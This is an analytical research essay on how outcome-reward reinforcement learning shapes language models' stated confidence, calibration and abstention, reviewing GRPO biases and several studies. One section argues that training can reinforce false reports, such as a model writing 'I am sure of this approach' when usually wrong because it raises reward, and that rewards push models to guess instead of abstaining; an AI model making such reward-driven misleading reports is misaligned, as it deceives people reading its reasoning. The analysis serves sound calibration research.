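*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this effect. Let *R* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence that goes with a response. The paper analyses the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of an update by the change in the model's output probabilities instead of the change in its parameters. Following the natural gradient of accuracy changes average confidence at a rate of Cov(*R*, φ), the covariance between being right and being confident. By the same algebra, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the variance of *R*, Var(*R*).

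In the worked example, Var(*R*) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and Cov(*R*, φ) is 0.24 × 0.08 = 0.0192. Confidence therefore rises by 0.08 for each unit of accuracy, which matches the slope above. So the covariance formula is compatible with a zero gradient on the report. Responses that already came with higher confidence become more common, and the average follows. (The formula is exact only if training can adjust the probability of each response separately. A real network can't do this, because its responses share parameters.)

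Ma and colleagues then argue that accuracy and calibration conflict. Their calibration objective penalises the distance between average confidence *C* and accuracy *a* on a given question. They claim that if the model is overconfident and its confidence is positively correlated with being right, the gradient that improves accuracy worsens calibration, because it also raises confidence that is already too high.

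But raising accuracy also raises the number that confidence should match. Their proof leaves this out, since it differentiates the penalty with respect to *C* and treats *a* as a constant. It does cite a third assumption where the proposition lists only two, so a condition that fixes *a* may have dropped out of the text. With a penalty of (*C* − *a*)² and both quantities free to move, the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative if they conflict, becomes

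$$\left\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \right\rangle = 2\,(C-a)\left[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi)\right] = 2\,(C-a)\,a(1-a)(1-d)$$

where *d* is the average confidence after right answers minus the average after wrong ones. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so *d* can't exceed 1. It equals 1 only if the model is fully confident after every right answer and has no confidence after any wrong one, and then *C* equals *a* and there is no overconfidence. For an overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the product is therefore always positive. In the worked example it is +0.065, whereas the published formula gives −0.006. The claimed conflict doesn't survive. It appears instead in *underconfident* models, for which higher accuracy widens the gap, as in the last row of the table.

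A narrower conflict remains if a trainer measures accuracy on the current batch, holds that figure fixed, and lets the calibration penalty update the reasoning as well as the report. An overconfident model can then reduce the penalty by choosing answers it is less confident in, which are more often wrong. This is a reason to keep the calibration signal away from the answer tokens, as Ma and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't show that training on outcomes alone makes reports worse.

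They also attribute overconfidence to the policy that maximizes the outcome reward, which they say puts all its probability on a single correct response. But their proof shows that any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so this is only one of many optimal policies. A policy that always writes the right answer followed by "50%" earns the same reward as one that always follows it with "90%".

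### Sampling noise and clipping

The updates to the report cancel only on average. In any one batch, the model may happen to state "90%" after most of its wrong answers, and the update will then make "90%" less likely. The next batch may make it more likely again. The reports therefore follow a random walk, with no bias toward high or low numbers.

An outcome reward doesn't depend on which report the model writes, so its effect on the report is like that of a random reward. Several groups have trained models on random rewards. They measured accuracy on mathematics, not confidence, but their results show how much training can change a model's output without a useful signal. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this 16 times from one checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open model, using the same saved responses each time. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average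 of only 4.5 percentage points, but one run finished at 80.0%. A single training run could likewise change a model's reports considerably by chance.

Noise does have a small average effect on how predictable a choice is. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated the expected change in entropy, a measure of unpredictability, after one update with random rewards. For two options with probabilities β and 1 − β, the change is proportional to −Φη², where η is the step size and

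$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Φ is positive when β is between about 0.18 and 0.82, so on average a fairly balanced choice becomes more predictable and a very lopsided one becomes less predictable. In the worked example, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, noise would tend to make the model settle on one of its two reports, but it could be either one.

*Clipping* introduces a more systematic bias. Trainers usually make several updates from one large batch, so the policy has changed by the time it learns from the later rollouts. To correct for this, they multiply each token's push by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. This correction alone keeps the expected push on the report at zero, if the earlier updates used other rollouts. But clipping removes a token's push once the ratio has moved too far in the direction of that push,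 typically above 1.2 for a positive advantage or below 0.8 for a negative one.

These limits are proportional, so a rare report reaches its limit after a smaller change in probability than a common one. After a right answer in the worked example, "50%" reaches its limit when its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.36, while "90%" can rise from 0.70 to 0.84. If chance updates carry "50%" past 0.36, the rollouts containing it stop pushing its probability up, but those containing "90%" keep pushing, so the net push is back toward "90%", the more common report. After a wrong answer the two reports are equally likely, so clipping favours neither. If "90%" were more common there too, "50%" would reach its lower limit first, and the net push would be away from "90%".

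In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derive the general result that the upper clipping limit makes a policy more predictable and the lower limit makes it less so, provided that one token usually has most of the probability. That condition held in the model they checked, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training. They also measured both effects in a single update with ordinary outcome rewards and the usual optimiser, AdamW. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005.

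After a right answer the advantage is positive, so only the upper clipping limit can affect the report, while after a wrong answer only the lower limit can. If a model's most frequent report is a high number, clipping should raise its stated confidence after right answers and lower it, less strongly, after wrong ones. Discrimination would improve slightly without being rewarded. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, both effects act on the same reporting rule. The stronger effect would probably outweigh the other and make the most frequent report more common after all answers.

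Researchers disagree about how much clipping matters in practice. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which they argue amplifies habits from pretraining. One such habit, reasoning in computer code without running it, rose from 65% of responses to over 90% with spurious rewards. The gains often did not appear in Llama and OLMo models.

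Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the idea on a problem much like choosing a report, in which two options are equally good on average. GRPO drifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start, but REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient without clipping, did not.

Chen and colleagues dispute the explanation of the gains in mathematics. In their runs with random rewards, the same Qwen model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they estimate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Mao and colleagues argue that the gains depend on the starting model and the prompt as well as the training algorithm.

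The ratio of 17 compares the sizes of the unclipped term and the clipping correction, but the unclipped term averages to zero and the correction may not, so the correction could still matter for reports. The total effect of random pushes grows with the square root of the number of updates, while that of a constant bias grows in proportion to the number, so a bias one-twentieth the size of the noise would overtake it after about 400 updates. Chen and colleagues also agree that clipping makes the policy more predictable under random rewards, which is the effect that matters for reports.

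### Length, format and the starting model

GRPO normally divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. If every report has the same number of tokens, this factor is fixed once the answer is, and the expected update is still zero. Otherwise, if *L* is the length of the text up to the answer and ℓ(*c*) is the length of the report, the expected update becomes

$$A\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\frac{1}{L+\ell(c)}\right]$$

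This has the same effect as rewarding short reports after right answers and long reports after wrong ones. It is a special case of the bias that Liu and colleagues identified for whole responses. The effect on confidence depends on whether confident or doubtful reports are longer. If the model expresses doubt in full sentences and confidence in a few words, the bias favours confident reports after right answers and doubtful ones after wrong answers.

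The bias is smaller when the answer is longer. After 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a 5-token report gets only 2% more weight per token than a 45-token report. After a 10-token answer, the shorter report gets 3.7 times as much weight per token as the longer one. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within a GRPO step, so the effect on length is small. In GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses at once, right answers dominate the update and responses get shorter. A model trained with GSPO would drift toward shorter reports, regardless of their content.

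Some trainers instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group. With eight responses of 2,000 tokens each, the choice between the short report and the long one then changes the weight by only about 0.25%. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method has a different bias, because it gives more total weight to right answers or wrong ones, whichever are longer. This bias changes how strongly training pushes on reports but adds almost no push in any particular direction.

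A *format reward* makes the gradient on the report nonzero more directly, because the reward then depends on the report. Ma and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1 on a single line and subtracted 1 from the reward if the model failed to follow the format. The share of responses that broke the format fell from 1.60% to 0.20% within 40 steps, in runs that also rewarded the number for accuracy. A format reward pushes the model from "I can't tell" toward a number, but it rewards 0.5 and 0.9 equally. The model's existing habits determine which number it gives instead of "I can't tell", and if they favour high numbers, average stated confidence will rise.

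The last bias comes from a penalty for departing from the starting model, which preserves that model's reporting habits, good or bad. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses a form of GRPO that subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence. This divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty has no effect on reports at first, because the policy still matches the reference. If other updates later raise the probability of "90%" after wrong answers from 0.5 to 0.8, the penalty pushes it back toward 0.5.

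Many reasoning runs leave this penalty out. Liu and colleagues explain that it is useful when a learned model supplies the reward, since such a model may be accurate only for text like its training data. A program that checks answers doesn't have this problem. Ma and colleagues set the penalty to zero, as did Chen and colleagues, so it didn't limit how much the reports could change in their runs.

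### Changes that come from other tokens

Apart from these biases, any systematic change in reports written after the answer must come from updates to other tokens. Updates to the answer tokens change parameters that the report also uses, and remarks made before the answer can affect whether the answer is right. Sections below cover both routes.

Answer updates can also change reports in a simpler way, by changing which mistakes the model makes. Suppose half of the wrong answers in the worked example come from untidy reasoning, after which the model states "90%" only 20% of the time. The other half come from neat reasoning with a hidden error, after which it states "90%" 80% of the time. The average confidence on wrong answers is then 0.70, as in the original example. If training removes the mistakes that come from untidy reasoning and leaves the others, the average rises to 0.82, even though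 the model would report the same confidence as before after any given piece of reasoning.

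## What happens to stated confidence when only outcomes are rewarded

If a model states its confidence after its answer, outcome rewards do not, on average, push that number up or down. The number can still change during training, because the answers and the reasoning before them change, and the same parameters produce all three. Experiments have found different effects on discrimination, which barely changed in one, rose in another and fell in a third.

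### Agents that predict their own failure

In one set of Hathidara's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B learned from recorded episodes of WebShop, a simulated online shop. In control runs with no reward for calibration, its stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.559 (95% interval 0.479 to 0.636), compared with 0.502 before training. With each of six calibration rewards, it reached between 0.820 and 0.882.

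The gap is large, but these runs don't really test outcome rewards. The task part of the reward went to outputs that copied the recorded action, whether or not the recorded episode succeeded, and the model never acted on its own choices. The starting figure is also artificially low. Before training, the model gave a confidence in the required format only 8% of the time, and Hathidara counted every missing one as 50%, which pulls AUROC toward chance. Counting only the confidences the model stated raises the untrained AUROC from 0.517 to 0.610 in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. Training without a calibration reward raised the rate of correctly formatted confidences in WebShop to 56%, so some of the small gain there may come from having more stated confidences to score.

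The live ALFWorld agent provides a better test. It was rewarded for finishing the chore and for stating its confidence in the right format. The agent states a confidence after each action, but its history includes only earlier actions and observations, so a stated confidence can't affect whether the chore gets done. In this control run, AUROC over the first three steps of each episode went from 0.689 to 0.708, a change of +0.019 (interval −0.010 to 0.051). With four rewards that included calibration, AUROC rose by between 0.048 and 0.101. The average stated confidence in the control run stayed at 47%, although only about 6% of steps came from successful episodes.

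The restriction to early steps matters because step number can itself predict success over whole episodes. On recorded episodes, step number and output length together predicted success better than the trained reports in two of three environments. For the live control agent, step number alone had an AUROC of 0.853 over whole episodes, compared with 0.754 for the agent's stated confidence, but step number did no better than chance over the first three steps.

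This near-zero result fits the derivation, but the control agent's success rate on the chores didn't improve either, going from 20.1% to 18.8%. Any effect that depends on the agent improving therefore had little chance to appear, and there was only one training run. The calibration reward also showed no advantage in one comparison in TextWorld, a set of text adventures. Hathidara compared the calibrated agent with a control that stated its confidence about as often. At ranking attempts at the same task in the first three steps, the calibrated agent's AUROC was 0.027 lower (interval −0.055 to 0.000).

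### A baseline in which discrimination rose

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on correctness alone, as a baseline for methods that reward confidence directly. They ran three random seeds each for mathematics and programming. The averages were as follows.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before | 0.439 | 0.472 | 0.644 | 0.911 |
| Mathematics, after | 0.706 | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.905 |
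| Code, before | 0.455 | 0.418 | 0.690 | 0.873 |
| Code, after | 0.581 | 0.182 | 0.753 | 0.763 |

The standard deviation of the final AUROC across seeds was about 0.06 in both domains, so the rise in code is no larger than the typical difference between runs. The rise in mathematics is more convincing. It also appeared in two smaller models, though the researchers ran only one seed for each. AUROC rose from 0.691 to 0.782 in the model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 0.641 to 0.813 in the one with 4 billion.

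Sampling noise partly explains the low starting figure, since a model that gives "0.8" and "0.9" similar probabilities will state either one at random. Fan and colleagues removed this noise by replacing the stated number with an average weighted by the model's digit probabilities. With these averages, AUROC in mathematics still rose from 0.765 to 0.864, with a standard deviation of 0.020, a smaller gain than with the stated numbers.

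Average stated confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence. The last column of the table is therefore a ceiling on average stated confidence, and the average is probably close to that ceiling because the model is so overconfident. In mathematics the ceiling hardly moved. The model kept stating about 90% confidence, and its ECE improved because it was right more often. In code the ceiling dropped by 11 points, so the model probably stated lower confidence after training, at least in some runs.

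AUROC can rise without any change in how the model reports confidence, although higher accuracy doesn't always raise it. Suppose the model always states 95% confidence on the half of the questions that look easy and 85% on the half that look hard. Before training, it gets 60% of the easy-looking questions and 28% of the hard-looking ones right. After training, it gets 95% and 46% right. Accuracy goes from 0.44 to 0.71, ECE from 0.46 to 0.20 and AUROC from 0.66 to 0.79, all close to the measured results in mathematics. The model has stopped making careless mistakes on easy-looking questions, so most of its remaining mistakes are on the hard-looking ones, where its stated confidence was already lower.

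The results across domains suggest that something like this happened. When Fan and colleagues tested the mathematics-trained models on code, the models had gained only 0.040 in accuracy and only 0.031 in AUROC. The code-trained models gained 0.125 in accuracy and 0.090 in AUROC on mathematics. Larger gains in accuracy generally came with larger gains in AUROC.

The position of the confidence report in the rollout also matters. The prompt asks for a solution with a final answer, then a written analysis of which steps could be wrong, then a number between 0 and 1. The model may not revise its answer in the analysis. Because the analysis and the number both come after the answer, the direct gradient on them is zero on average, apart from biases due to clipping and length. The length bias comes from GRPO's division by length, which favours short reports after right answers and long ones after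 wrong answers. It could be larger than usual here because the analysis can run to a paragraph. After a 2,000-token solution, a 100-token report gets about 10% more weight per token than a 300-token one. If longer analyses contain more doubts and lead to lower numbers, this bias would improve discrimination even though discrimination isn't rewarded. This is a guess, but removing the division by length would test it.

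### A run in which it fell

Ma and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, describe a very different trend. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. This is almost certainly the probability of the generated text rather than stated confidence, because they plot it alongside a measure of overconfidence that rises from 0.312 to 0.362, and their results table gives exactly these values for confidence computed from token probabilities. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

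The trend is hard to interpret even as a fact about token probabilities. The paper defines the confidence of a response as the product of its token probabilities, which would be close to zero for any long solution, so 0.88 is presumably some per-token average. It defines overconfidence as the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins. That part can't exceed total ECE, but after training the table lists 0.362 for overconfidence and 0.248 for ECE.

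In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured the probability of the single token that names the model's chosen option. In three Qwen3 models, this probability was above 0.99 in at least 94% of responses before training, and it stayed near 1 after GRPO. ECE still fell, which they attribute largely to better accuracy. They argue that the model has already decided during its reasoning and that this token only states the decision, like the "204" in the tiling example. The token's probability doesn't indicate how sure the model would have said it was if asked.

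Ma and colleagues also asked for a stated confidence, and their results count against the expectation that outcome training improves reports. The model became more confident and got worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532 on average, and it fell on each of the five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, and ECE improved from 0.435 to 0.372. By the same arithmetic as before, the ceiling on average stated confidence rose from about 0.90 to 0.95.

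Even when the reward targets calibration, a model with a low ECE may have become worse at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked three methods with such rewards through training and found that ECE improved while AUROC, which measures this ability, declined.

### Reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning

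Published reasoning models offer a further test, because some developers started from a model that others had already released. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared two such pairs. DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-OR1-32B come from reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, respectively. Both started from distilled models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate reasoning written mostly by DeepSeek-R1. Zeng and colleagues also tested ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes. Averaging the AUROC of stated confidence over their six benchmarks gives:

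| | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | Distilled, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 0.624 | 0.725 | 0.741 |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.641 | 0.738 | 0.777 |

Reinforcement learning improved AUROC in nine of the twelve comparisons, but most of the improvement over instruction-tuned models was already there after distillation. A model can therefore get most of the benefit by imitating long reasoning, with no outcome reward of its own. (The reasoning it imitates came from a model that did have outcome rewards, so this doesn't fully separate the two.)

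The largest single gain was on AIME problems, where Skywork's AUROC was 0.928, compared with 0.813 for the distilled model. Its accuracy was lower, at 51.3% compared with 65.7%, which is strange for a model trained on mathematics. Its ECE was also lower, and since higher accuracy can't explain that, Skywork must have stated much lower confidence on average, at most 70%. If many of its failures were obvious, such as solutions that never reached an answer, they would have been easy to rank below its successes.

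Distillation also accounts for a change in the other direction: the models decline to answer far less often. On two sets of factual questions, the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model declined 2,492 times, the distilled model 76 times and Skywork 63 times. At 14 billion parameters, the counts were 1,136, 102 and 103. Reasoning models seldom say "I don't know", but outcome rewards contributed little to this in these pairs.

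*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) made a more controlled comparison, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with several methods. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised accuracy but left AUROC roughly unchanged at 0.809, while supervised training on correct answers raised it to 0.879. The data included tasks in which the model evaluates its own answers, so the training didn't rely on task outcomes alone. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found reinforcement learning more useful. Confidence in a whole reasoning trace was the best guide to which completed traces to trust after reinforcement learning, though supervised training gave a better signal for when to stop reasoning early.

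Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied why long reasoning improves the confidence a model states after it. They varied the length of the reasoning in one distilled 32-billion-parameter model. On 270 questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens. On questions that only required recalling a fact, longer reasoning improved the stated confidence without making the answers more accurate. They then gave the reasoning to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, which had to predict the answer and its confidence. At about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the original model.

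Podolak and Verma's experiment shows that a report can become much more accurate just because the text before it contains more evidence. Outcome training that teaches a model to check its work and try alternatives would improve its reports in this way, without tying them more closely to an internal estimate. Podolak and Verma also conclude that the model has no direct access to its own uncertainty and has to write out alternatives before it can report any, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The reader's and the model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so the two often disagreed about which answers were doubtful, and the model may have used information that the reader lacked. Probes also detect information about success in activations, whether or not the model can put it into words.

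*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence in single responses from three open reasoning models. The average AUROC was 0.713 in mathematics, 0.738 in other sciences and 0.685 in the humanities. Mathematics should have scored highest if outcome rewards improved reporting mainly on the tasks they cover, though its figure is uncertain because one of its three tasks has only 60 problems. Averaging a model's stated confidence over several attempts helped most in mathematics, where eight attempts raised AUROC to 0.814. So a single stated number is quite noisy, even when the model has good information.

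### Why the results differ

The studies by Fan and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile, because both used GRPO on Qwen3-8B with the same set of mathematics problems. One difference is that Ma and colleagues asked for a confidence only in the tests afterwards, not during this training. Rollouts therefore never included a stated confidence, and any change in it came from updates to other text. After being trained to write a solution and stop, a model may handle an extra request poorly. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepCoder and Skywork presumably had no practice at stating confidence during reinforcement learning either, yet their discrimination mostly improved.

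Chance may explain much of the change in stated confidence under outcome rewards. If these rewards don't constrain stated confidence, it should drift differently in each run, as it does in the baseline runs of Fan and colleagues. Across three seeds in mathematics, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.062 with outcome rewards alone, compared with 0.009 and 0.012 for two methods that also reward the stated confidence. Accuracy varied by about 0.01 in all of them, so the extra variation was in the reports. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. Still, the fall of 0.077 that Ma and colleagues found is not much larger than one standard deviation, and they give no figures for the variation between training runs.

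It remains unclear what improved in the runs where AUROC rose. The model may have learned a better way of turning its reasoning into a number, or it may have kept the old way and made mistakes that were easier to recognise. A researcher could test this by saving a set of answers with their reasoning and asking the model for its confidence in each one before and after training. The model's reporting has improved if it ranks these saved answers better after training, but may not have if it does better only on its own new answers. Running this test on a frontier model of 2026 would be especially useful, since the matched comparisons here all involve open models from 2025 or earlier with at most 32 billion parameters.

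## Reports that change what happens next

Many reports come early enough to change the outcome. A model may write "I doubt this count" halfway through its reasoning, or "I don't know" in place of an answer, or tell another program how sure it is before that program decides what to do. The argument's third premise doesn't hold for these reports, so outcome rewards do train them, even though they don't systematically affect reports written after the answer. This training favours reports that lead to higher scores, and those reports aren't always accurate.

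### The gradient on a report that comes first

Let *h* be the text so far, and suppose the model makes a remark *c* next with probability *p*. Let *Q*(*c*) be the average reward of rollouts that continue with the remark, and *Q*(¬*c*) the average of those that continue without it. The expected update is

$$Q(c)\,\nabla p + Q(\neg c)\,\nabla(1-p) = \left[Q(c)-Q(\neg c)\right]\nabla p$$

The remark becomes more likely if making it raises the expected reward, and less likely if it lowers the expected reward. When the remark comes after the answer, the expected reward is the same with or without it, so the update is zero, as before.

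In the tiling example, half of the analyses are sound. Finishing a sound analysis succeeds 80% of the time, finishing a flawed one succeeds 20% of the time, and starting over succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose that writing "I doubt this count" makes the model start over, and that otherwise it finishes its current analysis. The remark then raises the chance of success from 20% to 50% after a flawed analysis, and lowers it from 80% to 50% after a sound one. Training therefore makes the remark more common after flawed analyses and rarer after sound ones, so the report becomes coupled to whatever in the activations distinguishes flawed analyses from sound ones.

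This only works if something in the activations separates sound analyses from flawed ones. Otherwise, the same reporting rule covers both, and the pushes of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel.

The remark also has to change what the model writes next. A model that writes "I doubt this count" and then finishes the analysis anyway earns the same reward as if it had written nothing. The remark also makes no difference to the reward if the model would have started over without it, which is possible because later tokens can use attention to draw on the same activations. Outcome rewards train a model to write down its doubt only to the extent that the words change the later text in ways the activations alone would not.

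### When useful and accurate reports differ

Let *q* be the current analysis's chance of success and *r* a fresh attempt's chance. Doubt is useful when *q* is below *r*, while the words "this is probably wrong" are accurate when *q* is below 0.5. The two conditions coincide in the example because *r* is 0.5. For any other value of *r*, the useful report is false when *q* is between *r* and 0.5.

Suppose the model has almost used up its token budget, so starting over would succeed only 5% of the time, while continuing its current, flawed analysis would succeed 20% of the time. If writing "I am sure of this approach" stops the model from starting over, the remark raises the expected reward from 0.05 to 0.20, and the update reinforces it. The model will be wrong four times out of five when it says this, so the remark would badly mislead someone reading the reasoning, even though writing it maximises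 reward.

Training can also reinforce false doubts. If checking takes little computation and raises the chance of success from 90% to 95%, training reinforces "Wait, this may be wrong" about work that is right nine times out of ten. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no definite answer, found something similar. A second model judged the responses for expressions of uncertainty. It found more uncertainty when the written reasoning was included with the final response, but more of that uncertainty was on questions that the model should have answered. This was especially true of s1, a model whose developers encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

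In general, a useful report is also accurate if each report leads to a particular action and that action is best in exactly the cases the report describes. The number of available actions limits how detailed the reward can train the reports to be. If a model does the same thing after writing "30%" as after writing "40%", the reward doesn't train it to use the two numbers differently.

### Admitting ignorance in the reasoning

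This route could plausibly reward introspection. Suppose a reasoning model gets a question that is too hard for it, such as the date of an obscure treaty. It could have memorised which questions it tends to get right, but checking for signs that it knows the answer may be more efficient. If it then writes "I don't actually know this date" in its reasoning, it is less likely to invent a date and can give the best response available to it. If that response scores better, training reinforces both the admission and whatever internal check led to it.

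Training by imitation pushes in the opposite direction. Both pretraining and later training on example responses teach the model to answer questions about itself as whoever wrote the text would have, regardless of what its own activations contain. A model that can introspect may therefore learn not to when asked about itself.

Outcome rewards shape the doubts that a model writes while working, and imitation shapes its replies to questions such as "How confident are you?" A model could therefore write informative doubts in its reasoning and still answer the direct question out of habit. This would explain why Kirichenko and colleagues saw reasoning models express uncertainty while working and then give a definite final answer. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain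 when it isn't.

Under a plain outcome reward, however, a model gains nothing by replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know", because both score 0. Admitting that it doesn't know a date raises its reward only if the admission leads to a right answer more often, for instance because the model then works the date out from other facts or runs a search. If it has no such alternative, the admission slightly lowers its average reward, since an invented date is occasionally right. The case for introspection therefore applies to questions the model can't answer only if the reward scores abstaining above a wrong answer.

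### Abstaining as a one-bit report

"I don't know" is a report with only one bit of information, since it says which side of some threshold the model's chance of being right falls on. The reward sets the threshold. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*k*. A model that is right with probability *q* expects *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) from answering, which is positive only if

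$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

For *k* = 3, the threshold is 0.75. For *k* = 0, it is zero, so answering is the better choice whenever there is any chance of being right.

The ordinary outcome reward is the case *k* = 0. It doesn't depend on a number written after the answer, but it does depend on whether the model abstains. If the model abstains with probability *p*, the expected push on the log-odds of abstaining is −*p*(1 − *p*)*q*. This is never positive, so training makes an honest "I don't know" less likely. The push is strongest on questions that the model can usually answer and zero on those it never gets right. A habit of guessing at the latter would therefore have to generalize from questions on which guessing sometimes worked.

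*AbstentionBench* provides evidence of such a spread. Its 20 datasets include questions with false premises, questions about unsettled matters, and mathematics problems with necessary information removed. On average, two reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less than the instruction-tuned models they came from. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science. Letting the reasoning model s1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate but didn't help it abstain, and it abstained less on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems.

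Those two models learned to reason by imitating another model's reasoning, so the 24% doesn't directly measure what outcome rewards do. A better test in the same study used Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Abstention on unanswerable questions mostly improved through the two earlier stages and got worse after the last one, reinforcement learning with rewards a program could verify. The judging model agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, but it judged every checkpoint, so its errors probably don't explain the difference.

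Developers also choose among models by their benchmark scores, which has a similar effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

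Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. This also makes abstention more informative, because a researcher can ask the same question under several rules. If a model answers when the threshold is 50% or 75% but abstains when it is 90%, its implied chance of being right is between 75% and 90%. Rewards that score a stated probability, covered in a later section, elicit the same information in one step. With the scoring rule stated, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so some of its earlier abstentions were on questions it could have answered correctly.

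Telling a model about penalties doesn't always make it abstain when it should, though. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that wrong answers would lose them up to 100 points and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong, even when they would have scored higher by never answering. Kumaran and colleagues had found that models do follow a stated confidence requirement on multiple-choice questions, possibly because those models had "abstain" as a listed option and were told the required confidence. A model given a penalty of 25 has to work out that it should be 96% sure before answering.

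### Training with a reward for abstaining

Mohamadi and colleagues then included the penalty in the training reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell below 2%.

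They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The results below exclude the few badly formatted responses.

| Penalty | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The table allows a rough check on whether the models abstained on the right problems. With a penalty of 1, the model abstained on about 6% of problems and lost 1 percentage point of right answers. If it was as capable as the unpenalised model, it would have got about one in six of those problems right, well below the 50% threshold. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 34% of problems and lost about 26 points, so by the same assumption it would have got about three-quarters of them right. That is below the 91% threshold,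 so abstaining was again the correct choice on average. The models had learned to report whether their chance of being right was above or below a threshold that moved with the penalty.

This is the clearest evidence that a reward on what the model does can produce an informative report. The report could still come from visible features of the question, such as the number of characters in a puzzle, rather than from an internal estimate, but a further result makes that less likely. When the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it the same question again, which raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. If abstentions had depended only on the puzzle, the model would have kept abstaining, so they seem to have depended partly on how the particular attempt went.

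*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining considerably reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can distort the threshold. Suppose a group has two responses, one that abstains and one that answers. If the answer is wrong, the abstention gets a reward of 0 and the answer gets −*k*, but the division turns these into advantages of +1 and −1 whatever the value of *k*. If the answer is right, the advantages are reversed. Answering therefore gains on average if it is right more than half the time, regardless of the penalty. Larger groups reduce the distortion. In a group of eight with one abstention, a penalty of 3 gives an effective threshold of about 67% instead of 75%. Mohamadi and colleagues avoided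 the problem by using Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division.

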